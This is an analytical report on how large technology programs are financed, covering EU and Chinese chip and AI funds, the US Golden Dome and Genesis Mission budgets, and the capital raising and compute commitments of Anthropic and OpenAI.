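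If a site cost €4 billion and the countries paid no more than the minimum, the money would come from three sources:

| Source | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| EU budget | 17% | €680 million |
| Participating countries | 17% | €680 million |
| Private investors | 66% | €2,640 million |

The seven-year budget can secure only the EU's own contribution. National governments decide theirs in their own budgets, and companies can withdraw until they sign binding agreements. The Commission's headline figure is therefore an investment target, and the Commission does not control most of the money. The current seven-year budget also ends in December 2027, so sites that take longer to build will depend partly on the next one.

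The EU has gone further with smaller, publicly owned supercomputers. It buys them through EuroHPC, a partnership with European countries that Britain declined to join in 2017 but joined later. Parsons put EuroHPC's total investment by 2027 at €10 billion. In September 2026 EuroHPC chose the French company Bull to lead a €387 million contract for an AI supercomputer (Kelly, 2026, *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*). That is about a tenth of the price of the gigafactory in the example.

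### China's semiconductor funds

China has raised much larger sums for its chip industry through state investment funds, the best known of which is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund. The government and state-owned companies promise the fund capital when it starts. Its managers then use the money to buy shares in chip companies, without needing a new vote by the legislature for each investment.

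| Fund | Started | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2014 | about 139 billion yuan |
| Second | 2019 | about 204 billion yuan |
| Third | 2024 | 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) |

The third fund starts with less cash than its official size suggests. Six state banks promised about a third of its capital and told their investors that they expected to pay it within ten years. The state controls these banks, so the promise is probably reliable.

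The first two funds supported SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and Yangtze Memory, which makes memory chips. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced SMIC chip, despite US restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China. We can't tell how much of that progress the funds caused, because the companies also received other subsidies and had strong reasons to replace foreign chips.

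Some of the failures were very expensive. Tsinghua Unigroup, the state-backed group that had built up Yangtze Memory, borrowed heavily to expand, defaulted on a bond in 2020 and went through a court-supervised reorganization, though Yangtze Memory kept operating. Hongxin, a separate company in Wuhan, planned to spend about 128 billion yuan on a chip factory with local government support. It ran out of money and closed in 2021 without producing chips commercially. The Big Fund had not invested in Hongxin, so its failure reflects worse on local subsidies than on the national fund.

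In 2022 the authorities investigated the Big Fund's president, Ding Wenwu, and Lu Jun, a former head of the company that managed its investments, for suspected corruption. In 2025 a court gave Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a suspended death sentence for corruption. The government still started a third fund two years after the investigations began, and made it larger than the first two combined. In the United States, a scandal of that size would have given opponents a strong argument at the next appropriations vote. The Chinese program's funding was more secure, but its managers also faced less outside pressure before the losses occurred.

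### Which risks each arrangement lowers

| | British spending review | EU seven-year budget | Chinese chip fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money arrives late | Low risk once the Treasury has set the budget | Some risk, because many governments must agree | Low risk, though shareholders may pay over years |
| Money is frozen | Some risk, because agencies can move little between years | Some risk for growing programs if the yearly budget is late | Low risk, because managers choose when to invest |
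| Money is withdrawn | High risk before a spending review, lower afterward | Lower risk for the EU's share, but not for private money | Low risk while the leadership supports the goal |
| Purpose changes | High risk, because ministers can act without a new law | Lower risk, because governments must renegotiate | High risk, because the leadership and managers have wide freedom |

Britain could copy part of China's approach by paying a project's whole budget into a separate fund at the start. If Hunt had done this with the £800 million in 2023, Labour would have had to take the money back, which would have been harder than declining to provide it. But a British government with a large majority can usually pass a law to recover unspent money, so the fund would have been safest if it had ordered the computer before the election.

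## Golden Dome: one large payment and no second one secured

Britain's Edinburgh supercomputer lost its funding because ministers had promised money that was not yet in any budget. Golden Dome, the US missile defense program, started in a much stronger position because Congress provided nearly $25 billion for it in a single law in July 2025. By November 2026 the program had committed all of that money, and it has no comparable sum for its next stage.

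President Trump ordered the program in January 2025, during his first week back in office. Its sensors and interceptors, some on the ground and some in orbit, are supposed to stop missiles of every kind before they reach the United States. The Pentagon wants a first working version by the summer of 2028 and the full system by 2035.

### Money that a continuing resolution could not hold back

The $25 billion came from the 2025 reconciliation law, which provided about $152 billion for defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). Some accounts put Golden Dome's share lower, at $23 billion in Federal News Network's *White House seeks $17.5 billion for Golden Dome* (2026), for example.

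Marcia Holmes, the program's deputy director, calls the 2025 money "colorless". Pentagon research, procurement and operations have separate accounts with their own rules, and officials call these categories "colors" of money. Golden Dome's managers could use the 2025 money to develop an interceptor and then buy it, and had several years to do so.

They had this freedom partly because the armed services committees handle defense money in a reconciliation bill, while the appropriations committees write the yearly spending bills. In 2025 Congress described broad purposes and some specific weapons, but it did not assign the money to the usual accounts or publish the usual line-by-line explanation.

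The unfamiliar process caused delays at first. *Golden Dome dreams face harsh budget reality* quotes Jeff Hanke, who runs the space business at defense contractor L3Harris, calling the process a "new animal" and reports him saying that companies would have liked to move faster. The pace then picked up. General Michael Guetlein, the program's director, said in August 2026 that his office had obligated 90% of the money. On November 16 Holmes put the figure at 100%.

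The continuing resolution (CR) that began on October 1 did not stop the work, because the 2025 money already covered the contracts. "We are quite frankly not concerned about the CR," Holmes told a defense conference, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

Fast contracting also left almost nothing for a later Congress to rescind. Golden Dome committed its money in about 16 months, while the Energy Department's clean energy demonstration office still had a third of its funds uncommitted after four years. But Golden Dome now has no reserve to pay for new work.

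### A second payment that depended on another bill

For FY2027 the Pentagon asked for about $17.5 billion for Golden Dome. Only $398 million of this was in the regular budget. The other $17.1 billion was part of a $350 billion request that Congress would have had to pass through reconciliation. The *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the administration's new name for the Pentagon, said the $17.1 billion would "create irreversible momentum".

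Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said in April that the department had used reconciliation for one-time increases and for more flexibility over when to commit the money. Golden Dome, which will take until 2035, is not really a one-time increase. The White House reportedly planned to move it into the regular budget after 2027, so the program needed one more reconciliation bill before then.

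Guetlein warned in August that Congress might not approve a second payment. If lawmakers could not agree on how to pay for the program, he said, "there is no Golden Dome", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Guetlein* (2026). The $25 billion Golden Dome had just received came from outside regular appropriations, so the program had no FY2026 funding level to fall back on under a continuing resolution and could start the next year with no new money.

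Guetlein also said the Space Force could decide to keep investing in some of Golden Dome's space projects if his office could not, according to Breaking Defense's *If funding falters, ‘there’s no Golden Dome,’ Guetlein warns* (2026). The Space Force also funds those projects, and military commands had already asked for many of the same capabilities.

On November 23, a week after Holmes said she was not worried, the White House asked Congress for a $5 billion anomaly in the next CR. It warned that without the money, Golden Dome would be "unable to continue production" begun with the 2025 funds. Both statements can be true, since existing contracts are funded but the next production orders are not. Both speakers also had an audience to persuade, as Holmes was reassuring a conference about the program's progress and the White House was asking for money.

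The $5 billion is a yearly rate. If the next CR ran to March 31, the program could normally commit about half of it by then. *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR* reports that the White House asked for permission to commit the money faster. Congress had not decided by early December.

| What Congress might do for FY2027 | New money for Golden Dome | Share of the request |
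|---|---|---|
| Extend the CR without an anomaly | None | 0% |
| Pass the House committee's spending bill | $0.4 billion | 2% |
| Grant the anomaly for a full year | $5 billion | 29% |
| Pass the Senate committee's spending bill | $9.8 billion | 56% |
| Pass the whole request, including reconciliation | $17.5 billion | 100% |

### The Senate committee's offer

Senate appropriators had been skeptical for months. In June they called the plan to rely on another reconciliation bill "a terrible risk" (Novelly, 2026, *‘A terrible risk’: Senate appropriators dim prospects of another defense reconciliation bill*). Ken Calvert, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on defense spending, had told Air Force officials in April to put their priorities in the regular budget or an emergency request.

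The Senate committee's own bill, released in November, offered $9.4 billion for Golden Dome on top of the $398 million in the regular request. The senators wrote that the Pentagon's overreliance on reconciliation "threatens the success" of a long-term program they support. They rejected a special Golden Dome fund and put the money into two existing budget lines. They also asked for an independent cost estimate within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

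Golden Dome's managers would get a little over half of what they wanted, with less freedom to move it between uses. But regular appropriations, unlike reconciliation money, normally set the rate for the next CR. If Congress provided $9.8 billion this way in FY2027 and then missed its deadline again, the program could probably continue at close to that rate in FY2028. If Congress provided $17.1 billion through reconciliation instead, Guetlein would face the same problem a year later.

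The offer also shows why the Pentagon wanted to avoid the regular budget. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, the senators moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request, about a fifth of it, into the regular bill. They did not raise the bill above the roughly $1.1 trillion the Pentagon had requested in regular money, so the money had to come from other programs. They freed some money for higher priorities by funding several ships in increments, including a Columbia-class submarine and a frigate. Later Congresses will have to provide the rest of the money for those ships.

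### $185 billion or $1.2 trillion

Estimates of Golden Dome's cost differ widely. Trump put it at $175 billion in May 2025. Guetlein raised the figure to $185 billion in March 2026 to speed up work on the space-based parts. In May 2026, the Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimated that a system like the one in Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion.

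The program's $185 billion estimate covers about ten years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*, while the Congressional Budget Office's $1.2 trillion estimate covers 20 years of development, purchases and operation. The different periods explain only part of the gap, because the program's estimate averages $18.5 billion a year and the Congressional Budget Office's averages $60 billion.

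The rest probably comes mainly from what each side assumes the government will build. The Congressional Budget Office worked from the 2025 order because it did not have the program's actual design, and it described its estimate as "one illustrative approach", according to PBS News (2026). Guetlein says outside estimates do not represent the system he is building, but his office has published little that anyone could use to check this. The Senate committee complained that the new estimate was far from the numbers the program had given it.

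The interceptors in orbit make up about 70% of the Congressional Budget Office's acquisition costs, which come to just over $1 trillion. The office assumed 7,800 satellites at $22 million each, according to *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*. That gives

7,800 × $22 million = $172 billion

for the first set, which is nearly the whole of Guetlein's budget. To reach a missile within a few minutes, the satellites have to fly so low that air drag limits their working life to about five years. The government would then have to replace a fifth of them every year:

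1,560 × $22 million = $34 billion a year.

If the real system needs a tenth as many satellites, replacing them would cost about $3.4 billion a year at the same price per satellite. Golden Dome would still need new money every year after it was built, so a large first payment could pay to start the system but not to keep it running.

Even if the $185 billion estimate is right, the 2025 law covered less than a seventh of it. Congress would still have to provide about $160 billion.

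### AI and drones took the same route

The Pentagon relied on the same reconciliation bill for most of its new AI plans. The $350 billion request included $102.5 billion (29%) for AI and autonomous systems.

More than half of that, $53.6 billion, was for drones, defenses against drones, and the software and people to operate them. The money would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office the Pentagon set up in 2025. The group had received $225.9 million in FY2026, and the regular FY2027 budget requested only $1 billion for it. So 98% of a planned 240-fold increase depended on a bill that Congress had not written.

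Another $46 billion was for computing. Separate Pentagon offices now buy their own clusters of AI chips, an approach the Pentagon's overview calls inefficient and "fiscally unsustainable". The Pentagon wanted government-owned AI infrastructure instead, with regional computing centers in the United States and abroad, a central site for training models, and portable units for troops. The Congressional Research Service lists a $29.5 billion project called the Artificial Intelligence Arsenal, presumably part of this plan, and shows no request for regular funding for it. Smaller requests covered $2.4 billion of classified AI work and $500 million for projects such as using AI in intelligence reports and maintenance.

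Appropriators replaced very little of this money. The House committee gave the autonomous warfare group the $1 billion in the regular request. The Senate committee added $3 billion and spread it across the military services. Together, these amounts would be about 7% of what the Pentagon wanted. The House committee's bill contained nothing for the AI Arsenal, and the defense authorization bills that the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had produced by September contained nothing for it either.

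The computing plan is in a weaker position than Golden Dome, which at least received its first payment. If the AI Arsenal had no regular funding in FY2026, it would get nothing under a CR and would probably count as a new start. A one-time payment could buy the chips, but the computing centers would also need electricity and staff every year and new chips after about five years. The Pentagon would have to pay for these from its regular budget, which did not yet include the project. Reconciliation could still work for a computing center if Congress put the operating costs into the regular budget from the start.

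### After the November elections

Republicans passed the 2025 reconciliation law alone because they controlled the presidency and both chambers. Democrats gained seats in November 2026, so Republicans will not have the votes to pass another such law alone when the new Congress meets in January.

McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, judged that another reconciliation bill was unlikely. The Republicans could still try before January, but many of them doubted the $350 billion even before they lost the election. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said a bill of that size is "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). He thought a smaller one would first have to cover the shortfall that Venezuela and Iran had left in the defense budget. Golden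 Dome and the AI projects would have to compete for whatever remained.

The regular budget may also tighten. The Democrat expected to replace Rogers has talked about limiting defense spending to $1 trillion, less than the appropriations committees approved for FY2027. Analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen told clients that "Trump 'branded' projects are dead" (quoted in Demarest and Novelly, 2026, *Key Pentagon priorities in peril after Democratic sweep*).

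NASA's Orion capsule survived after Obama canceled Constellation, and parts of Golden Dome's hardware could similarly continue under another name. Its contracts already have $25 billion in funding, and the Space Force wants some of the same satellites. The Senate committee's plan to use existing budget lines might make this easier, because a new majority could drop Trump's name for the program and keep the radars and interceptors it wanted. The space-based interceptors are the most vulnerable to cancellation, since they are the most expensive part in the Congressional Budget Office's estimate and would need replacing for as long as the system operates.

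## The Genesis Mission: a national AI program without its own appropriation

The Genesis Mission is a US government program that aims to use AI to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade. President Trump launched it by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order put the Department of Energy in charge and compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. The only new money Congress had clearly provided for what became the mission was $265 million for AI in scientific research, in the same 2025 reconciliation law that gave Golden Dome nearly $25 billion.

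An executive order can assign work to agencies but can't appropriate money. The Energy Department had to pay for the mission from its existing budgets, the small sum in the reconciliation law, and whatever companies would contribute.

### Where the first awards came from

The reconciliation law provided $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), according to IFP, a think tank that studies innovation policy. Congress passed the law more than four months before the executive order, so the mission took over existing AI money.

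The department announced the first awards, worth over $320 million, on December 10, 2025. They paid for the American Science Cloud, a shared system for scientific data and AI models, and for a consortium to build new models. Another 14 projects covered robotics and automated laboratories, and 37 smaller awards went to data and model development. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported that most of the money went to the national laboratories. *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (Department of Energy, 2025) attributes the funding to the reconciliation law and "other DOE appropriations" but does not give the amount from each.

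In March 2026 the department opened a $293 million competition, which drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. This brought the total, including the first awards, to about $613 million. Even if all of the $265 million went into these two rounds, at least $348 million, or 57%, had to come from elsewhere. IFP traces most of the funding to the department's regular appropriations, mainly the Office of Science's budget of around $8 billion a year, and to money that laboratories set aside for research they choose themselves.

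The Department of Energy also publishes its total AI spending, which includes commercial AI tools for its own staff. These figures, in millions of dollars, come from its *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

| Part of the department | FY2025 enacted | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI and quantum office | — | — | 1,200 |
| Office of Science | 274 | 373 | 370 |
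| NNSA | 176 | 283 | 225 |
| ARPA-E (high-risk energy research) | 118 | Undecided | Undecided |
| Everything else | 202 | 234 | 174 |
| Total (rounded) | 769 | 889 | 1,969 |

Without the new office, the department's AI spending would fall by about 13% in FY2027, the first full budget year after the president declared AI for science a national mission. The whole planned expansion depended on one $1.2 billion request.

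### How much of the $5 billion was new

In July 2026 the White House announced "more than $5 billion in Federal commitments" to the mission from over 15 agencies. The announcement, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), gives no breakdown and names no new appropriation. It lists datasets and research facilities as well as awards among the agencies' contributions, so the total may include the value of things the government already owned.

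Individual agencies gave some figures. Those for Energy, Defense and NASA come from AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), and those for the National Science Foundation (NSF) come from UIDP, a group that promotes research partnerships between universities and companies.

| Agency | Amount | Purpose or timing |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Over $1.3 billion | FY2027 money |
| Defense | Over $200 million | FY2026 money |
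| NSF | $400 million | Network of automated laboratories |
| NSF | $83 million | Data infrastructure |
| NSF | Up to $100 million | Possible program for AI-ready datasets |
| Energy | Over $250 million | Research awards from the department's budget |
| NASA | Over $100 million | Estimate for the next few years |

These add up to about $2.4 billion, less than half of the announced total. More than half of the $2.4 billion is Defense money for FY2027, which Congress had not appropriated by early December.

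Only the $265 million from 2025 can be traced to a new vote for AI in science. It equals about 5% of the $5 billion, and the department had awarded some of it before the announcement. The rest appears to be money that agencies had, or expected to get, for research in general. E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* similarly describes the announcement as an effort to redirect federal science spending. On the day of the mission's summit, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee that total federal research funding would decline in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

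Redirected money can still pay for useful work, and an agency can move it faster than Congress can pass a bill. But relying on it leaves the mission without dedicated funding. A future NSF director who prefers other subjects can direct the same money elsewhere without asking Congress to cancel anything.

### What companies contributed

Companies and nonprofits contribute through the Genesis Mission Consortium. Their pledges totaled over $800 million in July 2026 and $2.5 billion by November, when the consortium had about 70 members. The pledges include computing credits, access to AI models, cloud storage, staff expertise and some direct funding, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Google, for example, promised $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units companies use to charge for a model's use.

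A laboratory can't use computing credits to pay its graduate students or its electricity bill. Credits also cost a company with spare capacity less than their stated value. Still, researchers who would otherwise have bought the same services save money, and the pledges don't depend on a vote in Congress.

Private partners also helped the mission get its first supercomputer without the $1.2 billion. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was running in less than a year. Under a deal announced in October 2025, the chipmaker AMD and its partners would supply capital and machines, the department would host the machines, and both sides would share the computing time. The government gets a machine sooner this way but can use only part of its computing time.

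### The request for $1.2 billion

The department created the Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum in a November 2025 reorganization (McKenzie 2025, *FYI science policy briefs*). In April 2026 the White House requested $1.2 billion for the office, which would oversee the mission and pay for several new AI supercomputers. APS News (2026) reports that these would be at Oak Ridge and at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. The request included no money for the American Science Cloud, which the department had called a cornerstone of the mission four months earlier.

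The money would come from unspent balances of the 2021 infrastructure law, part of the $4.7 billion that the president wanted to move to new purposes. The regular budget of the Office of Science would fall by $1.1 billion, or 13%, according to the Congressional Research Service. The two changes would nearly cancel out. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* shows that the offices under Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, would together gain $116 million.

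If Congress had agreed, the department would have bought supercomputers with one-time money while the regular budget that pays for much of its research shrank. The new office would then have needed a regular appropriation in FY2028 to run and eventually replace the machines. Golden Dome had the same problem after it spent its first payment.

The House Appropriations Committee left the $1.2 billion out of its bill. The same bill moves some infrastructure money to nuclear reactors, so the committee did not object to reusing that money in general. Congress had also moved $1.5 billion of it to other energy programs in FY2026, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *House Appropriations Committee Passes FY2027 Dept of Energy Funding Bill*. The committee's bill still gives the Office of Science $8.525 billion, $125 million more than in FY2026, which the committee says increases support for AI,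 including Genesis. But AGU (2026), a society of earth and space scientists, reported that the committee asked for more detail on the mission's costs and the infrastructure it needs.

IFP supports more money for the mission but had a similar complaint, that Genesis had 26 "challenges", from fusion energy to predicting water supplies, while the Manhattan Project had one goal. The department has since raised the number to 33. IFP wants it to choose a few with results that Congress can measure, such as a stated cut in the cost of nuclear cleanup. It admits this would be politically difficult, because legislators whose local laboratories lost out might oppose the funding. A long list gives more legislators a reason to support the mission but makes it harder to explain what $1.2 billion would buy.

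The Senate Appropriations Committee released its draft in November and did not fund the request either. It recommended a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three Energy Department offices, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). That is 39% of the $1.2 billion the White House requested, but the White House wanted extra money for one office, while the committee's ceiling would cap what existing offices could spend on the mission. Gil told Wilkinson that the program was "limited by funding" and that it could not reach its intended scale "without Congress making it their own".

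### What the mission can do under a continuing resolution

The Energy Department started FY2027 under a continuing resolution (CR) that runs to December 11. The Genesis Mission can continue because its projects draw on accounts that had money last year. At the FY2026 rate of $889 million a year, the department could spend about $175 million on AI during the CR's 72 days. The new AI and quantum office had no appropriation in FY2026, so the CR provides nothing for its supercomputers.

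In this respect, not having its own appropriation helps the mission. A separate new program would have had to wait for a full-year bill, but the department announced 18 new Genesis projects on October 8, a week into the continuing resolution. Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, put the 12 larger ones at $159 million. Most of the department's money stays available until it is spent, so the department could probably pay for the projects with funds from earlier years.

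### The rule on multi-year awards

For more than a decade, Congress has included a rule on multi-year awards in the department's yearly spending acts. It applies to the energy and science programs, but not to nuclear weapons work. The department may sign a contract, grant or cooperative agreement lasting several years only if it does one of two things:

- It provides the money for the whole period at the start.
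- It states in the agreement that later payments depend on future appropriations, and notifies the appropriations committees at least three days in advance.

A stricter provision covers the Office of Science. It must fully fund any multi-year award of $1 million or less at the start.

The mission's smaller grants, of $500,000 to $750,000, fall below that limit. If the Office of Science pays for one that lasts more than a year, it must provide all the money up front. The department can pay for larger awards year by year. The largest Genesis award, for using AI to design, license and run nuclear plants, is worth $60 million over three years. If the department spread the payments evenly, it would need $20 million in the first year, and the other $40 million would depend on later votes.

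Suppose an office has $90 million a year for projects that each cost $10 million a year for three years. With full funding, it can start three projects every year, and each is safe from a later budget cut. If it pays year by year, it can start nine projects at once but has no money for new ones until the fourth year. If Congress cuts the budget to $60 million in the second year, the office has to stop three of the nine or shrink them all.

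The department may already be relying on money that Congress has not yet approved. AIP reports that the $60 million award was about a fifth of the total for the 278 projects announced in July, which implies a total of roughly $300 million. The larger October awards raise this to about $460 million, well above the $293 million the department had advertised. The department may have added money from the current budget, but some of the difference is probably for later years. Researchers with these multi-year awards may therefore not have funding secured for every year of their projects.

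### What other research lost

Because the Office of Science's budget stayed fairly level in FY2026, more money for Genesis meant less for something else. The Biophysical Society's *BPS in the Beltway* (2026) reported that the department would redirect about 10% of the office's existing research budgets to the mission. That figure presumably covers only research funding, since 10% of the office's entire $8.4 billion budget would be $840 million, nearly three times the size of the competition. According to the society, the rising cost of running large facilities had already reduced funding for new and renewed grants in some programs.

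Nuclear physics may have lost the most. Almeida (2026), writing for a company that helps researchers find grants, says that nuclear physicists at the national laboratories learned in March that their research budgets would fall by about a third in FY2026, and that the money was going to Genesis. Almeida is a weaker source than the others. The department's figures show AI spending within nuclear physics rising from $20 million to $34 million that year. That $14 million increase could hurt a small research program, but it is unlikely to explain a one-third cut across the field.

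*Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil disputes that his office is diverting research funds. The dispute may partly be about definitions. A grant to apply AI to particle collisions still pays physicists, so the department can count it as physics. But a physicist whose experiment has no use for AI, and whose grant is about to expire, would see it as a loss. The competition's six-week deadline made the shift harder for researchers who had planned around ordinary grants.

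The FY2027 request proposed much larger cuts, reducing biological and environmental research by 54%, from $854 million to $396 million, and basic energy sciences by over $500 million. The House committee reversed most of the cut to biological and environmental research, bringing its funding back to $800 million.

### FASST, the plan that came before

The Biden administration's Energy Department proposed a similar program in mid-2024. Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology (FASST) would have used the national laboratories' data and computers to build AI models for research and national security. Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced a bill to authorize $2.4 billion a year for five years, but it did not become law. IFP notes that FASST never got past the planning stage.

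FASST came too late in Biden's term. Biden had already sent Congress his FY2025 budget, so the first regular chance to request money would have been the FY2026 budget, after the election. He left office in January 2025, and Congress funded all of FY2025 with continuing resolutions. Genesis got further with the same kind of plan mainly because it started in the first year of a presidency and used existing budgets.

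### Why the exascale project survived

The Exascale Computing Project finished without guaranteed multi-year money. It began in 2016 under Barack Obama, continued through Donald Trump's first term and ended under Joe Biden, at a cost of about $1.8 billion. Its purpose was to prepare software and technology for the first American exascale computers. The department bought the machines separately, for roughly $500 million to $600 million each. The first, Frontier, passed the exascale mark at Oak Ridge in 2022. The second, Aurora, was about two years late, mostly because Intel had trouble making its chips.

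Trump's first full budget request, for FY2018, was much like his request for FY2027. The FY2018 request proposed cutting the Office of Science by about a sixth while spending more on exascale computing. Congress rejected the cut and funded exascale computing. It could do both because the exascale money was in the Office of Science's regular budget, where appropriators could raise the total.

The pace of growth probably mattered too. The Office of Science's annual appropriation for computing rose from $621 million in FY2016 to just over $1 billion in FY2021, or about 10% a year. A program growing at that rate loses little under a continuing resolution of a few months. The Genesis request would have more than doubled the department's AI spending in one year.

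The exascale project also had a result that anyone could check, which was whether a computer reached the required speed and ran useful scientific programs. Congress could therefore judge whether the next year's funding was buying progress. That is much harder for the Genesis Mission, with its 33 challenges and a promise to double the productivity of science.

Local support is a weaker explanation for the difference. Lamar Alexander of Tennessee, Oak Ridge's home state, chaired the Senate subcommittee that funded the department during much of the exascale project. But Genesis has a similar ally in the House, Chuck Fleischmann, whose district includes Oak Ridge. He chairs the subcommittee that wrote the FY2027 bill, and the bill still left out the $1.2 billion that would have helped pay for a supercomputer at Oak Ridge.

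## How private AI laboratories raise capital, and how firm it is

The $1.2 billion that appropriators refused the Genesis Mission is a small sum for the leading private AI companies. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, raised about a hundred times as much by selling shares. But much of the money in AI announcements is less certain than money from a share sale. Some of it depends on future revenue or on data centers that have not been built yet, and a few of the largest pledges have already shrunk.

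### What the companies have in hand

Anthropic sent regulators a confidential draft of its share-sale documents on June 1, 2026, less than a week after raising $65 billion from private investors, according to youraireference.pages.dev (2026), a small AI news site. By the time it published the documents in October, the company had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

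Anthropic's share sale grew in its last few days. On November 17, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) still offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, worth at most $64 billion. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that investors had bought 1,127 million shares at $83, for $93.5 billion. The widely reported $81 billion leaves out 147 million shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy. Existing shareholders received about $1.9 billion of the money. Seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of shares at the same price.

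Anthropic therefore received about $117.6 billion before fees. The Manhattan Project's peak-year share of the economy would come to roughly the same amount today.

Anthropic's suppliers have also promised it further financing, but with conditions.

| Source of Anthropic's money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and investments before the share sale | $131 billion | In hand |
| Public share sale | $91.6 billion | In hand, before fees |
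| Shares sold to suppliers | $26.0 billion | In hand |
| Further financing from Google | Up to $20 billion | Depends on revenue targets and computing agreements |
| Further financing from Amazon | Up to $15 billion | Comes in $5 billion steps as computing capacity arrives |
| Notes bought by Broadcom | Up to $42 billion | Covers chip rent only |

*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the terms of Anthropic's funding from Google and Amazon. Google can defer money tied to the revenue targets, although Anthropic said it had historically exceeded them. Google's $20 billion may since have fallen by as much as half, because the agreement reduces it if Google uses an option to buy shares alongside the public sale.

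Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, leases equipment to Anthropic and will accept up to $42 billion of debt in place of rent. Anthropic can never draw this money as cash. The debt normally carries 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the balance every quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The rate is 13% on debt issued during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". If Anthropic deferred $1 billion of rent for five years at 9%, it would owe about $1.56 billion.

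OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still privately owned and publishes less financial information. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. It had $130 billion on its balance sheet in December, according to a person familiar with its finances cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (Huxiu, 2026). At that rate the $130 billion would last about three years, if OpenAI can spend all of it.

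The largest cloud companies, which own many of the data centers, also borrow. They were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). A company gets the cash from a bond at the start, and the buyers can't demand it back early just because they have changed their minds about AI. The company still has to repay them even if its data centers stand empty.

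Google also guaranteed up to $44 billion of other companies' lease payments on data centers it does not own, up from $6.5 billion the previous September (Dina, 2026, *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*). It pays only if a tenant stops paying.

### How a company can promise ten years of payments

Unlike a federal agency, a company can sign an unconditional ten-year contract based on revenue it hopes to earn, if its managers approve and a supplier accepts the risk.

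Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, total $900.9 billion and run to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The terms of its largest contracts vary a good deal.

| Supplier | Amount | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion through July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it |
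| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion through April 2036 | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion through May 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity that Microsoft never delivers |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029 | From early 2027, on 90 days' notice |

Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculated from the amended filing that Anthropic's minimum spending commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total $276.2 billion. Anthropic owes this money "regardless of actual usage". For example, if it had agreed to spend at least $15 billion with Google and used only $9 billion of computing, it would normally still owe the other $6 billion. However, Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, so they have to spend heavily on buildings and chips before they receive most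 of its money.

If Anthropic could not pay, a supplier could sue and would probably cut off service. In a US bankruptcy, Anthropic could generally reject the contract, and the supplier would have to share Anthropic's remaining assets with other creditors. A government, by contrast, will almost certainly pay what it owes, but it usually keeps the right to end a contract when its priorities change.

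In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future sales under contract, or 4% of what it must pay the three cloud companies. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of them can leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

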